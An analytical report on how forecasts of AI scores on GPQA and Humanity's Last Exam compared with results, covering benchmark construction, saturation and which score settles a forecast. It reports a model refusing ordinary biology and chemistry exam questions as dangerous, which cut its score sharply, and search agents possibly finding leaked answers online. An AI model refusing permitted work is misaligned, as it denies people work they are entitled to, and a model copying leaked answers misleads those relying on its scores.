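# Forecasts of when AI would master GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and how they turned out

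## The two question sets and what was being forecast

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, that academic specialists wrote to measure what AI models know and can work out. The models are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from very large bodies of text and answer in writing. GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, appeared in November 2023 and covers biology, physics and chemistry. HLE appeared in January 2025 and covers more than a hundred subjects. A model's score on either benchmark is the percentage of questions it gets right.

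Developers quote scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam when they release a model, and since 2023 researchers, commentators and amateur forecasters have tried to predict how high the scores would go and when. Judging those forecasts requires some knowledge of how the makers of each test chose their questions, because that choice largely determined the starting scores.

### Building GPQA

David Rein and seven colleagues introduced GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question offers four answers, so a blind guesser gets about 25%. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in a question's field got 65% right, or 74% not counting clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, nine points above chance, although they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour on the average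 question. This result is the basis for the "Google-proof" in the name.

People disagree about what ability this selects for. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a commentary in From the New World, points out that the outsiders were PhD candidates with an incentive to do well, and treats the questions as a test of retrieving information that a search engine cannot reach. Results in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) count partly against that view. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with o1, a model it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Longer thinking seems to have helped a great deal on questions that require derivation, and rather little on those that depend on knowing a fact.

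Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page by the evaluation company Vals AI, the subset includes only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts answered correctly. This excludes questions that non-experts can look up, and questions that the experts got wrong, which are the most likely to have a wrong official answer. Epoch AI (2024), a research institute that tracks AI progress, chose Diamond for its benchmarking hub as the higher-quality part of GPQA.

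Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another company's results page, lists scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside the subset, but those percentages are for GPQA as a whole. The original validators' scores on Diamond's 198 questions would not give a reliable human baseline either, because their answers helped decide which questions were included. OpenAI recruited a new group of PhDs to take Diamond. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, and o1 scored 78%, making it the first model to beat such a group. The 70% figure is best treated as rough because it comes from OpenAI, whose model won the comparison.

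### Building HLE

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, ran the HLE project. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a first version with 3,000 questions. After a public review to find errors and questions that a web search could answer, the makers cut the set to 2,500. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the final version in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and about 14% of all questions require an image. Multiple-choice questions make up 24%, and the rest require an exact short answer.

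Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam. They competed for a $500,000 prize pool ($5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500) and were offered co-authorship.

Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions differently from GPQA. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on the leading models of the day, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, because a model might guess the answer. If six models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right about 74% of the time, so requiring every model to fail would have rejected most of the good questions.

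The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors refine them, but did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Organisers and expert reviewers chose from the roughly 6,000 that remained. The makers published most of the final questions and kept the rest private. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest its developer had trained it on the public ones.

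Scores on Humanity's Last Exam began near zero because its makers had removed questions that the models could already answer. On the revised set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. A program that guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank could expect to score up to about 5%, so three of the four models did no better than guessing. The models scored above zero partly because their answers vary between runs, so a model may correctly answer a question it got wrong when the question was submitted. The makers warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

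DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was not used to filter HLE's questions, scored 8.5% on those without images. The filtering had evidently selected questions that exposed weaknesses shared by a whole generation of models, not just quirks of the ones used. But it could not identify questions that the next generation would also fail, so HLE's launch scores are poor evidence of how much models had to improve. GPQA's makers filtered its questions with people, and models never started from zero on it. The old GPT-3.5 scored about 31% in Vals AI's runs, a little above chance.

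HLE also lacks the human baseline that GPQA has. The main text of the 2026 paper reports no human score, and because the exam covers over a hundred subjects, it is hard to see who could take it. Forecasters of HLE have therefore had to choose a round-number threshold, such as 50%, instead of asking when a model would outscore experts, as forecasters of GPQA could.

### Saturation and the ceiling

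Saturation is the state in which leading models score so close to the highest attainable score that the set no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the second half of that definition into a calculation. They take the best score on a set, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and estimate how large a gap between the two could arise by luck:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

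Here m is the number of questions, and they take its square root so that very large sets do not dominate the comparison. They divide the actual gap by SE to get R, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). An index near 1 means the top five are indistinguishable.

On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's best score on GPQA Diamond was 95.45% and its fifth best was 93.94%. With m at about 14, the square root of 198, SE is 8.4 points, R is 0.18 and the index is 0.97, well inside the band that Akhtar and colleagues label "very high". With all 198 questions counted, the index drops to 0.64, which they would call only "moderate", but the 1.5-point gap is still far short of the 4.4 points needed to separate the models with 95% confidence. When Akhtar and colleagues varied the shrinking rule across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed but fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks kept the same label,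 so the ranking is more reliable than the labels.

They acknowledge that the index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest attainable one, so a question set on which five models are all stuck at 30% would also look saturated. They call that condition stagnation, and a stagnant set can become useful again once a new kind of model arrives.

To tell whether a question set is saturated, you also need to know its ceiling, the highest score a perfect answerer could get. The ceiling is below 100% when some official answers are wrong, because a perfect answerer loses those marks. HLE's makers estimate that experts disagree with about 15% of its official answers. A forecast that names a threshold above the ceiling cannot come true by honest means.

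Matching human experts on a question set is different from saturating it. o1 outscored the PhDs OpenAI tested on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, but the set continued to distinguish between models for a good while afterwards. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it as "clearly saturated" after "remarkable staying power".

Knowing in advance when a benchmark will saturate is useful because companies and governments consult such scores when they decide what to deploy or regulate, and after saturation a much better model and a slightly better one get the same score. Vals AI no longer runs Diamond on new models, since the results would add nothing. Replacements are slow to make, as the HLE effort shows, and Epoch AI expects them to become more expensive. In its view, text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer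 within hours are now obsolete as benchmarks, and every alternative takes more time and money. HLE's makers have announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to move to when models near the ceiling of the original. Saturation is common enough to plan for, since Akhtar and colleagues found it in 29 of their 60 benchmarks, more often in older ones.

### Kinds of forecast

In the HLE preprint, Phan and colleagues called it "plausible" that models could pass 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. They gave no probability, and it is hard to say what result would have proved the forecast wrong. The 2026 version, which came out after that date, omits the sentence. It also drops the preprint's description of HLE as the final academic benchmark of its kind, which was a forecast of sorts.

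A commentator's forecast in a newsletter or interview is usually less precise. It may not give a date or say whether a model that can search the web counts. Whoever checks it later has to fill in the missing terms, and their choices can bias the verdict.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open publish rules in advance for how each question will be resolved, meaning how its result will be decided. Many volunteers enter probabilities, which the site typically combines into a median forecast, the middle value of the group. When people forecast a number, there is also a middle-half interval, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If the forecasters are well calibrated, half of the results will fall outside such intervals, so a single miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

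On Manifold, a prediction market, people trade with play money on how a question will resolve. If a contract pays out when a model scores above 90% by December, and it trades at 30% of its payout, the implied probability is about 30%. Traders with relevant information have a reason to trade on it, but in a market with a handful of participants, one of them can set the price.

In a survey, a chosen panel answers the same questions at about the same time, which allows comparison between groups such as AI researchers and experienced forecasters. Survey answers don't change afterward, whereas a forecasting platform's median or a prediction market's price can move with every new model, so any fair comparison has to note the date of each forecast.

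### Reading the errors

In a hypothetical example, a set of chemistry questions is released in January, when the best model scores 10%. In February, a platform's median forecast for the best score on 31 December is 40%, with an interquartile range of 30% to 52%. The best score on that date turns out to be 55%.

The signed error is the forecast score minus the actual score, or 40 − 55 = −15 points. The minus sign means the forecasters underestimated progress. If the best model had reached only 30%, the error would have been +10, meaning they had overestimated it. The actual score was also three points outside the interval.

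Suppose the same forecasters expected a model to cross 50% in June of the second year, but one did so in October of the first. The timing error is the number of months between the date forecast for a threshold and the date a model reached it. Here it is eight months, and the forecast was too slow. If no model had crossed 50% by December of the second year, the forecast would have been at least six months too fast, and the final error would still be unknown.

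A forecast's error in points and its error in time can differ widely. Soon after a question set is released, a single new model may raise the top score by twenty points, so a forecast can be far off in points but only weeks off in time. Near the ceiling, scores rise slowly, and a small error in points can mean a large error in time. If the chemistry set's best score takes a year to rise from 88% to 90%, a forecast that is one point too high may be half a year off on the date.

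## Deciding which score settles a forecast

Calculating a forecast's signed error or timing error requires an actual score, and HLE rarely has only one. At the end of 2025, reports gave the best score as 38%, 41%, 50%, 53% or 55%. Each figure was accurate, but the tests differed in which questions the model had to answer, whether it could search the web, who ran the test and how many models contributed to an answer. A forecast of 50% was right or wrong depending on the figure chosen.

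### Full set or text-only subset

About one HLE question in seven requires an image, so developers of models that cannot process images report scores on the text-only subset instead. This subset contains 2,158 of the 2,500 questions, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which the video-call company compiles from developers' announcements. Scale AI, which helped create HLE, also lists text-only scores on a separate leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), where the best score in April 2025 was 18.57%.

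A text-only score can hide an almost total failure on the exam's image questions. Zoom's table gives both full-set and text-only scores for four systems. Without the image questions, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, score about a point and a half higher, and Zoom's own system scores two points higher. Grok 4 Heavy, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scores more than six points higher, rising from 44.4% to 50.7%. If both of its scores come from the same run, Grok 4 Heavy got about 1,110 questions right on the full set, and about 1,094 of those needed no image. That leaves about 16 correct answers on the 342 image questions, or 5%, compared with about 40% for Kimi K2.5.

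### With or without tools

Tools make a bigger difference. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full*, a page that collects published results, lists scores with and without them. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro rises from 37.5% to 45.8%, GPT-5.2 from 34.5% to 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 30.8% to 43.2% and Kimi K2.5 from 30.1% to 50.2%. Kimi K2.5 moves from last of the four to first.

Comparing scores achieved with and without web search can mislead. In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research, a web-searching agent that works on a question for up to half an hour, scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. Fortune (2025) called this a nearly threefold jump over the roughly 9% scored by o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But those two models answered without tools, so some of the jump came from access to a search engine.

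Search also makes cheating possible, intended or not. Zoom points out that search engines have indexed copies of HLE and papers that discuss its questions, so an agent may find an answer instead of working it out. Zoom marks the systems whose developers mention some kind of filtering, and warns that blocking only one site is not enough. Grok 4 Heavy has no mark, but that only means Zoom found no mention of a filter.

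### Developer's own figure or independent run

The choice of score matters less for GPQA Diamond than one might expect. Epoch AI compared its own runs with the scores that eight developers had announced or endorsed, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. xAI reported 87.5% for Grok 4, and Epoch AI measured 87%. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. However, Epoch AI's standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison could only detect overstatements of at least four to six points. Six of the eight announced scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's.

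A score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Some recent models decline questions that their developers consider dangerous, which in biology and chemistry can include ordinary exam questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI first ran Claude Fable 5 with a fallback that passed refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18%. With refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%. The higher score includes answers from Opus 4.8, and the lower one reflects Fable 5's caution as well as its knowledge.

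Scoring HLE is more complicated because most of its answers are short pieces of text, and a judge has to decide whether they match the official answers. Scale AI, which runs models on the exam for its own leaderboard, uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and notes that another judge could give slightly different results. The effect seems small, since Google reported an unaided score of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and the Center for AI Safety got 38.3%.

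An independent run does not rule out that a developer trained its model on the questions, because all these runs use the public set. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* therefore separates models released after the exam from earlier ones. Scores on the private questions would allow a check, but Scale AI does not publish them.

### One model or several answers combined

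A developer can also run a model several times, or run several models, and combine the results. Grok 4 scored 38.6% on HLE with tools, and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies in parallel, scored 44.4%. On the text-only subset, the heavy version of Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51.0% against 44.9% for the ordinary one, and the heavy version of Alibaba's Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 38.3% against 32.9%. These gains of 5.4 to 6.1 points came without any change to the underlying model.

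Zoom's entry, Federated AI, draws on several models, so whether it counts as "a model" is partly a matter of taste. Such systems should arguably count in a forecast about what AI can do, but not in one about how fast models improve.

### Which version of the questions

Phan and colleagues launched HLE with 3,000 questions, cut it to 2,700 and fixed it at 2,500 on 3 April 2025. To find questions that a web search could answer, they looked for those that a model got right with search and wrong without it, then checked each one by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve. The changes hardly affected the scores of models working without search. o1 scored 8.3% at launch, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and 8.0% on the final set.

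Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam in February, before the exam's makers removed the questions that search made easy, so it would probably have scored lower on the final set.

Newer versions of Humanity's Last Exam could cause more confusion. HLE-Rolling, which is regularly updated, has had errors corrected and some easy questions replaced by harder ones. On 22 September 2026 the exam's makers also introduced HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on this subset, which would be surprisingly high on the original exam, and a careless judge could use that score to settle a forecast about the original.

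### GPQA Diamond from 2023 to late 2026

Models normally answer GPQA Diamond without tools, so its score history is fairly simple. The latest scores below come from Epoch AI's runs, as collected in LLM Reference's *GPQA*. Those rows give the date of the run, and the others give the date the model was released or announced.

| Month | Model | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | GPQA's makers, best of several set-ups |
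| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 78% | OpenAI (Vals AI got 73.2%) |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | OpenAI (Vals AI got 84.1%) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87.5% | xAI (Epoch AI got 87%) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.8% | Epoch AI, via LLM Reference |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | Epoch AI, via LLM Reference |

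Models passed the expert baseline in September 2024 whichever score is used, since even Vals AI's lower score for o1 beats that of the PhDs OpenAI tested. OpenAI's 87.7% for o3 is less certain, because OpenAI announced it months before releasing the model, when outsiders could not check it, and Vals AI's figure is 3.6 points lower. A forecast of 85% by the end of 2024 would have been correct by OpenAI's figure but not by Vals AI's.

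After that the record barely moved for most of a year. Gemini 3 Pro took it past 90% in November 2025, and the date for 95% depends on the evaluator. In Vals AI's runs, the first model to reach 95% was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026. In Epoch AI's runs, the earliest score above 95% that LLM Reference lists is GPT-6 Astra's, from the end of August. The two dates are six months apart, but the difference in scores is tiny on a set of 198 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% with 189 correct answers, and one fewer would have put it just below 95%. Vals AI has since archived its Diamond leaderboard, so it will not add more scores.

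### HLE from January 2025 to late 2026

HLE scores are in two columns. The left column gives scores without tools, from runs by the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The right column gives developers' own scores with tools, mostly as listed by Zoom, and several of these combine more than one answer. All scores are for the full set.

| Month | Without tools, makers' runs | With tools, developers' figures |
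|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 8.0% (8.3% on the launch version) | |
| February 2025 | | OpenAI deep research, 26.6% (earlier version of the set) |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 Heavy, 44.4% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 25.3% | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 38.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 45.8% |
| December 2025 | | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0%; Zoom Federated AI, 53.0% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46.4% | Poetiq Meta-System, 55.0% |
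| March 2026 | | GPT-5.4 Pro, 58.7% |
| April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview, 64.7% |
| November 2026 | Leader on Scale AI's board, 54.8% | |

The table lists the month of each model's release, except in the first row, which marks the exam's launch, and the last, which shows the leaderboard on 24 November. Claude Mythos Preview still held the record with tools when Zoom last updated its table, on 23 July 2026.

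With tools, the best score passed 25% in February 2025, 50% in December 2025 and 60% in April 2026. Without tools, GPT-5 scored just over 25% in August 2025, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The makers' runs had not reached 60% by late November 2026.

It is harder to date when a model first passed 50% without tools. On 1 May 2026, the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard was still 46.4%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test, a record at the time. Anthropic released that model on 9 June. Zoom lists 64.5% for it with tools, so the 53% was presumably scored without them, which makes June the most likely month.

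Press reports often quote a score from one column, with or without tools, and don't mention the other. Live Science reported that the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam as of 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. That was its score without tools. By then Zoom's table listed several systems above 50%, including Deep Think at 53.4% with tools.

### Did a model exceed 50% on HLE by the end of 2025?

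HLE's makers had called this plausible when they launched the exam. The table applies the choices in turn.

| What counts | Best score by 31 December 2025 | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only subset, tools, combined answers | Zoom Federated AI, 55.2% | Yes, from 9 July |
| Full set, tools, combined answers | Zoom Federated AI, 53.0% | Yes, from 29 December |
| Full set, tools, nothing combined from different developers' models | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0% | No, level |
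| Full set, no tools, developer's figure | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 41.0% | No |
| Full set, no tools, makers' run | Gemini 3 Pro, 38.3% | No |

The earliest score that could settle the forecast as a yes is Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7% in July 2025, on the text-only subset of Humanity's Last Exam. On the full set, Grok 4 Heavy fell almost six points short of 50%. Kimi K2 Thinking's heavy version and a system called DeepWriter also passed 50% on the subset by the end of 2025.

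OpenAI announced on 11 December that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 50.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam has 2,500 questions, so a score that rounds to 50.0% means 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 correct answers, and only 1,251 is more than half. The forecast used the word "exceed", so the published figure does not satisfy it. In practice, a difference of one question is not meaningful, because a score near 50% on this exam has a margin of error of about two points either way.

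Zoom's 53.0% exceeded the threshold two days before the deadline, but it is the weakest evidence of the lot. Zoom announced the result for its own system, which combined several models, and it also owns the leaderboard that lists the score. If the forecast requires a single model with tools, the first qualifying score is the 50.2% that Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, less than four weeks late.

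Without tools, the answer is clearly no, even on the text-only subset. The best figure from any developer was the 41.0% that Google announced in November 2025 for an earlier version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is about 1,025 correct answers on the full set. If all of those had been on text-only questions, its score on the subset would still have been only 47.5%. The scores from the benchmark's makers were also too low. Gemini 3 Pro's 38.3% was still the top score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard on 2 February 2026, so no model there can have scored higher in December.

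The crossing therefore came in either July 2025 or about June 2026, depending on the judge's choice of rule. If the makers' remark is read as a forecast of exactly 50%, it was 11.7 points too high by the dashboard but 3 points too low by Zoom's result.

### The forecasting platforms' rules

Good forecasting questions specify most of this in advance. For *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), Good Judgment Open's staff will take the score from the Center for AI Safety's dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the dashboard's scores as the Center's own evaluations, so developers' announcements don't count. The question's rules don't mention tools, but the starting score they quote for Gemini 3 Pro, 38.3%, is close to Google's score without tools and far from the 45.8% with them.

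Good Judgment Open describes HLE as a set of 2,500 questions, but the column that settles the forecast is in the dashboard's "Text Capabilities Index". It is unclear from the rules whether the Center for AI Safety includes the image questions there. A model released in mid-December might also not be counted if the centre hasn't tested it by the deadline.

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, offers contracts for several score thresholds on Humanity's Last Exam. According to Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026* (2026), a contract pays if any language model achieves at least the stated accuracy before that date and the score is verified on a Center for AI Safety website. Matching the threshold is enough, so a score like GPT-5.2 Pro's would have met the 50% contract's requirement if the centre had confirmed it.

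These terms don't mention tools either. Anthropic announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 64.7% with tools, but this evidently didn't settle the 60% contract. The contract closes early once a model qualifies, and people were still trading it on 21 May, at 56 cents on the dollar.

### Which score to use

When a forecast comes with rules, those rules determine which score settles it, even if they look odd afterwards, because the forecasters were predicting what the judge would find. A Good Judgment Open forecaster who ignored scores achieved with tools read the question correctly.

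Many forecasts don't specify which score should settle them. The fairest test is then a score measured in the same way as those the forecaster could see. Anyone predicting HLE results in January 2025 could start from o1's 8.3%, an unaided score from a run by the benchmark's makers. Judging those forecasts by a December score from a system with web search would add a one-off gain of eight to twenty points to the models' own progress. Forecasters would then look too cautious for reasons that have little to do with how well they judged the trend.

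For HLE, the score on the full question set without tools, as measured by the benchmark's makers, should settle a forecast. The report should also give the best score with tools whenever it would reverse the verdict. Scores with tools are a reasonable alternative because the makers wrote about what "models" could do, and people who use AI at work have search and code available. If a forecast was meant as a warning about capability, a score without tools understates what AI could do. But developers report their own scores with tools, under conditions that differ, and leaked answers may have raised some of them.

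The makers' runs can also lag behind model releases. The version of Scale AI's leaderboard last updated on 7 August 2025 has a best score of 25.3%. A judge relying on it at the end of the year would have used a score 13 points below the Center for AI Safety's figure, because the leaderboard lacked the models released that autumn. It is safer to check both boards and date each model by its release.

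For GPQA Diamond, the scores developers report are good enough to settle most forecasts, provided that refusals are not an issue. But if a forecast names a threshold near the top of the scale, the date AI reached it is best treated as a range, such as February to August 2026 for 95%, and a forecast that falls within that range was on time.

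## Forecasts for GPQA

David Rein and his colleagues, who built GPQA, expected models to get much better at it. They wanted questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and such experiments matter only if models will one day overtake experts. Nobody can score their expectation, because it had no threshold or date. Within a few months, traders and forecasters were making forecasts that had both.

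### Beating the experts in 2024

Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?* probably opened before mid-March 2024, since its description gives GPT-4's 39% as the current score and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had reached about 60% by mid-March. The market's creator set the human level at 74% and allowed models to use tools. One trader later recalled that the price was only 50% with five months to go, around the start of August. OpenAI's o1 scored 78% on GPQA Diamond six weeks later.

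The price rose after o1, but only to 85% by November. The remaining doubt was mostly about how the market would be resolved. The creator had said early on that his 74% came from GPQA's extended set of 546 questions, and nobody had published o1's score on that set. One trader was about 95% sure that o1 with web search could beat the experts on it, but less than 25% sure that anyone would check. Others wanted to use Diamond, where the validators had scored 81.3%, a figure inflated by the way the questions were chosen. The creator eventually accepted Diamond. In December, OpenAI's o3 made the dispute irrelevant, since it beat 81.3% in both OpenAI's own test and Vals AI's.

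### The best score before 2025

On 24 March 2024 a Metaculus user, romeodean, opened the question *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* It was part of *AI Benchmarks* (2024), a Metaculus series by the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard. The best score at the time was 59.5%, which Claude 3 Opus got by answering each question 32 times and taking the most common answer. The final median forecast from 31 people was 87.6%, and the result was 87.7%.

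An error of a tenth of a point looks like superb forecasting, but the question stayed open until 31 December. *Tracking AI Progress*, a personal website, dates o3's first results to 20 December, and 87.7% was the GPQA Diamond score that OpenAI announced for it. Forecasters therefore had eleven days in which to type in the answer. The final median mostly shows that enough of them read the news. The same thing seems to have happened on a companion question about GAIA, a test for AI assistants, where the final median was 65 and the result 65.12, according to romeodean (2024), in *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?*

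The median forecast from March or mid-2024 would be a better test, but no figure is available for either date, and it is hard to infer one from the trend. A forecast that assumed no further progress from 59.5% would have been 28 points too low, while one that extended the rise from GPT-4's 39% in November to 59.5% in March, about five points a month, would have exceeded 100% before the end of the year.

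Two other forecasts can partly stand in for the missing median. If the Manifold price of 50% for passing 74% is right, traders' median forecast in August was about 74%. This estimate is rough because the price is second-hand and some traders may have been worried about how the market would be resolved rather than about the score. If so, their median forecast for the score itself was higher.

The other forecast comes from Metaculus' *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores*, which asked about GPQA Diamond over several years. An early set of forecasts had medians of 80.5%, 87.5%, 93.9% and 97.8%, without years beside them. The question later listed 2024, 2025, 2026 and one further year, so 80.5% was presumably the forecast for 2024, with a middle-half interval of 78.5% to 83.3%. The bottom of that range is just above o1's score, which suggests that people made these forecasts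 after o1 came out in September. The top is well below o3's score, so they can't have known about o3.

| When | Forecast of the best score by the end of 2024 | Signed error against 87.7% |
|---|---|---|
| About August 2024 | About 74% (from the Manifold price) | About −14 points |
| Between o1 and o3 | 80.5% | −7.2 points |
| 31 December 2024 | 87.6% | −0.1 points |

The forecasters' error halved when o1 appeared and disappeared when o3 did, so they updated well, but only after each release. In the autumn, when they had o1's score and at most a little over two months left, they expected a gain of two or three points. The actual gain was nearly ten, which put the result more than four points above their interval. Vals AI's lower score for o3, 84.1%, would cut the error to −3.6 points but would still fall outside the interval.

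The same Harvard series had a Manifold version, which counted any credible public result before 1 January 2025 if no human had helped the system. No prices from it are available. One trader's comment suggests that some bets were made with little care. After o1's release, he wrote that the answer might already be 93%, but the passage he quoted was about AIME, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI had reached 93% there by choosing among 1,000 attempts at each problem. A trader in the market on human experts made the same mistake, attributing the 93% to GPQA Diamond.

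### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). Aschenbrenner (2024) described how quickly AI had mastered earlier tests and named GPQA as one of the hardest still unsolved. He wrote that Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on it and PhDs in the relevant field about 80%, and he expected AI to solve it "in the next generation or two".

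His first reason was how quickly models had improved on older question sets. They had reached about 90% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, within three years of its release in 2020. On MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021, the best score had risen from about 5% to 50% in a year and was by then above 90%. His second reason was growth in the inputs to AI. He estimated that the computing power used for training grew about threefold a year, that better algorithms contributed a similar gain, and that developers could gain more by removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting models use tools or think for longer.

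The second argument gives a reason to expect higher scores on GPQA, but it can't date any particular score because it doesn't convert computing power into exam marks. The record of older benchmarks is more useful for forecasting if GPQA was the same kind of test as MMLU and MATH, only harder, which it more or less was.

Aschenbrenner did not define what he meant by "fall". He called MMLU and MATH "basically solved" at around 90%, so that score is probably the fairest threshold. However, a caption in the essay also says models would probably reach the level of expert PhDs "soon".

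| What "fall" might mean | When it happened | Months after the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the PhDs OpenAI tested (just under 70%) | September 2024, o1 | 3 |
| Beating the 80% he gave for PhDs | December 2024, o3 | 6 |
| 90%, his level for "basically solved" | November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro | 17 |
| 95% | February to August 2026 | 20 to 26 |

A "generation" is just as vague. He counted two between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, or two years each. At that pace, a generation or two after June 2024 would fall between mid-2026 and mid-2028, and models reached 90% seven months before that window began. If a generation is just a major release, o1 and o3 made two generations within six months. The top GPQA score was then about 88%, slightly short of his own standard.

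*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's scorecard of the whole essay, is more generous. It puts the time to saturation at roughly 18 months and calls that "almost exactly the prediction window". But Aschenbrenner gave no window in months, so the timing error can't be calculated. When the best score was 60%, he correctly predicted that models would saturate GPQA as they had earlier benchmarks. On the reading closest to his own chart of generations, his forecast was a little slow.

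He may also have had better information than most forecasters. He wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field, or "SF-gossip", and according to the scorecard, people in San Francisco's AI circles do know more about what goes on inside the companies. He had predicted that developers would let models think for longer before answering, and three months after the essay came out, o1 raised the GPQA record by doing so. But this approach was not yet the consensus even inside the companies when he published, according to the scorecard.

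### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The multi-year Metaculus question is the best record of GPQA forecasts because people made forecasts on it both before and after o3. In October 2025 its median was 93% for 2025 and 98.2% for 2026. Both medians moved a little as people revised their forecasts. At one point romeodean's question was listed with medians of 92.8% and 98.1%, and at another with 93.5% and 97.2%. Only about twenty people took part, so a few revisions could cause changes of this size.

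The table uses 92.4% as the 2025 result. AI Stats, a site that collects developers' announced scores, lists that figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. An announced score is the closest match to the way Metaculus settled 2024. Vals AI's best run in 2025 was 91.7%, for Gemini 3 Pro. The October forecast fell between the two scores, within about a point of each.

| Year | Median after o1, before o3 (middle-half interval) | Median in October 2025 | Best score | Signed errors |
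|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80.5% (78.5–83.3%) | Already settled | 87.7% | −7.2 |
| 2025 | 87.5% (83.8–91.9%) | 93% | 92.4% | −4.9, then +0.6 |
| 2026 | 93.9% (89.4–97.4%) | 98.2% | 96.4% by October | −2.5, then +1.8 so far |

Assuming the rows are in order of year, the forecasts from before o3 were too low for all three years, but the error shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5, and the result for 2026 is well inside the interval. Forecasters were about right on the eventual score but expected slower progress. At the end of 2024, o3 reached the score they had forecast for the end of 2025.

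The errors shrank partly because scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room to underestimate high scores. A forecast of 93.9% could have been at most 6.1 points too low.

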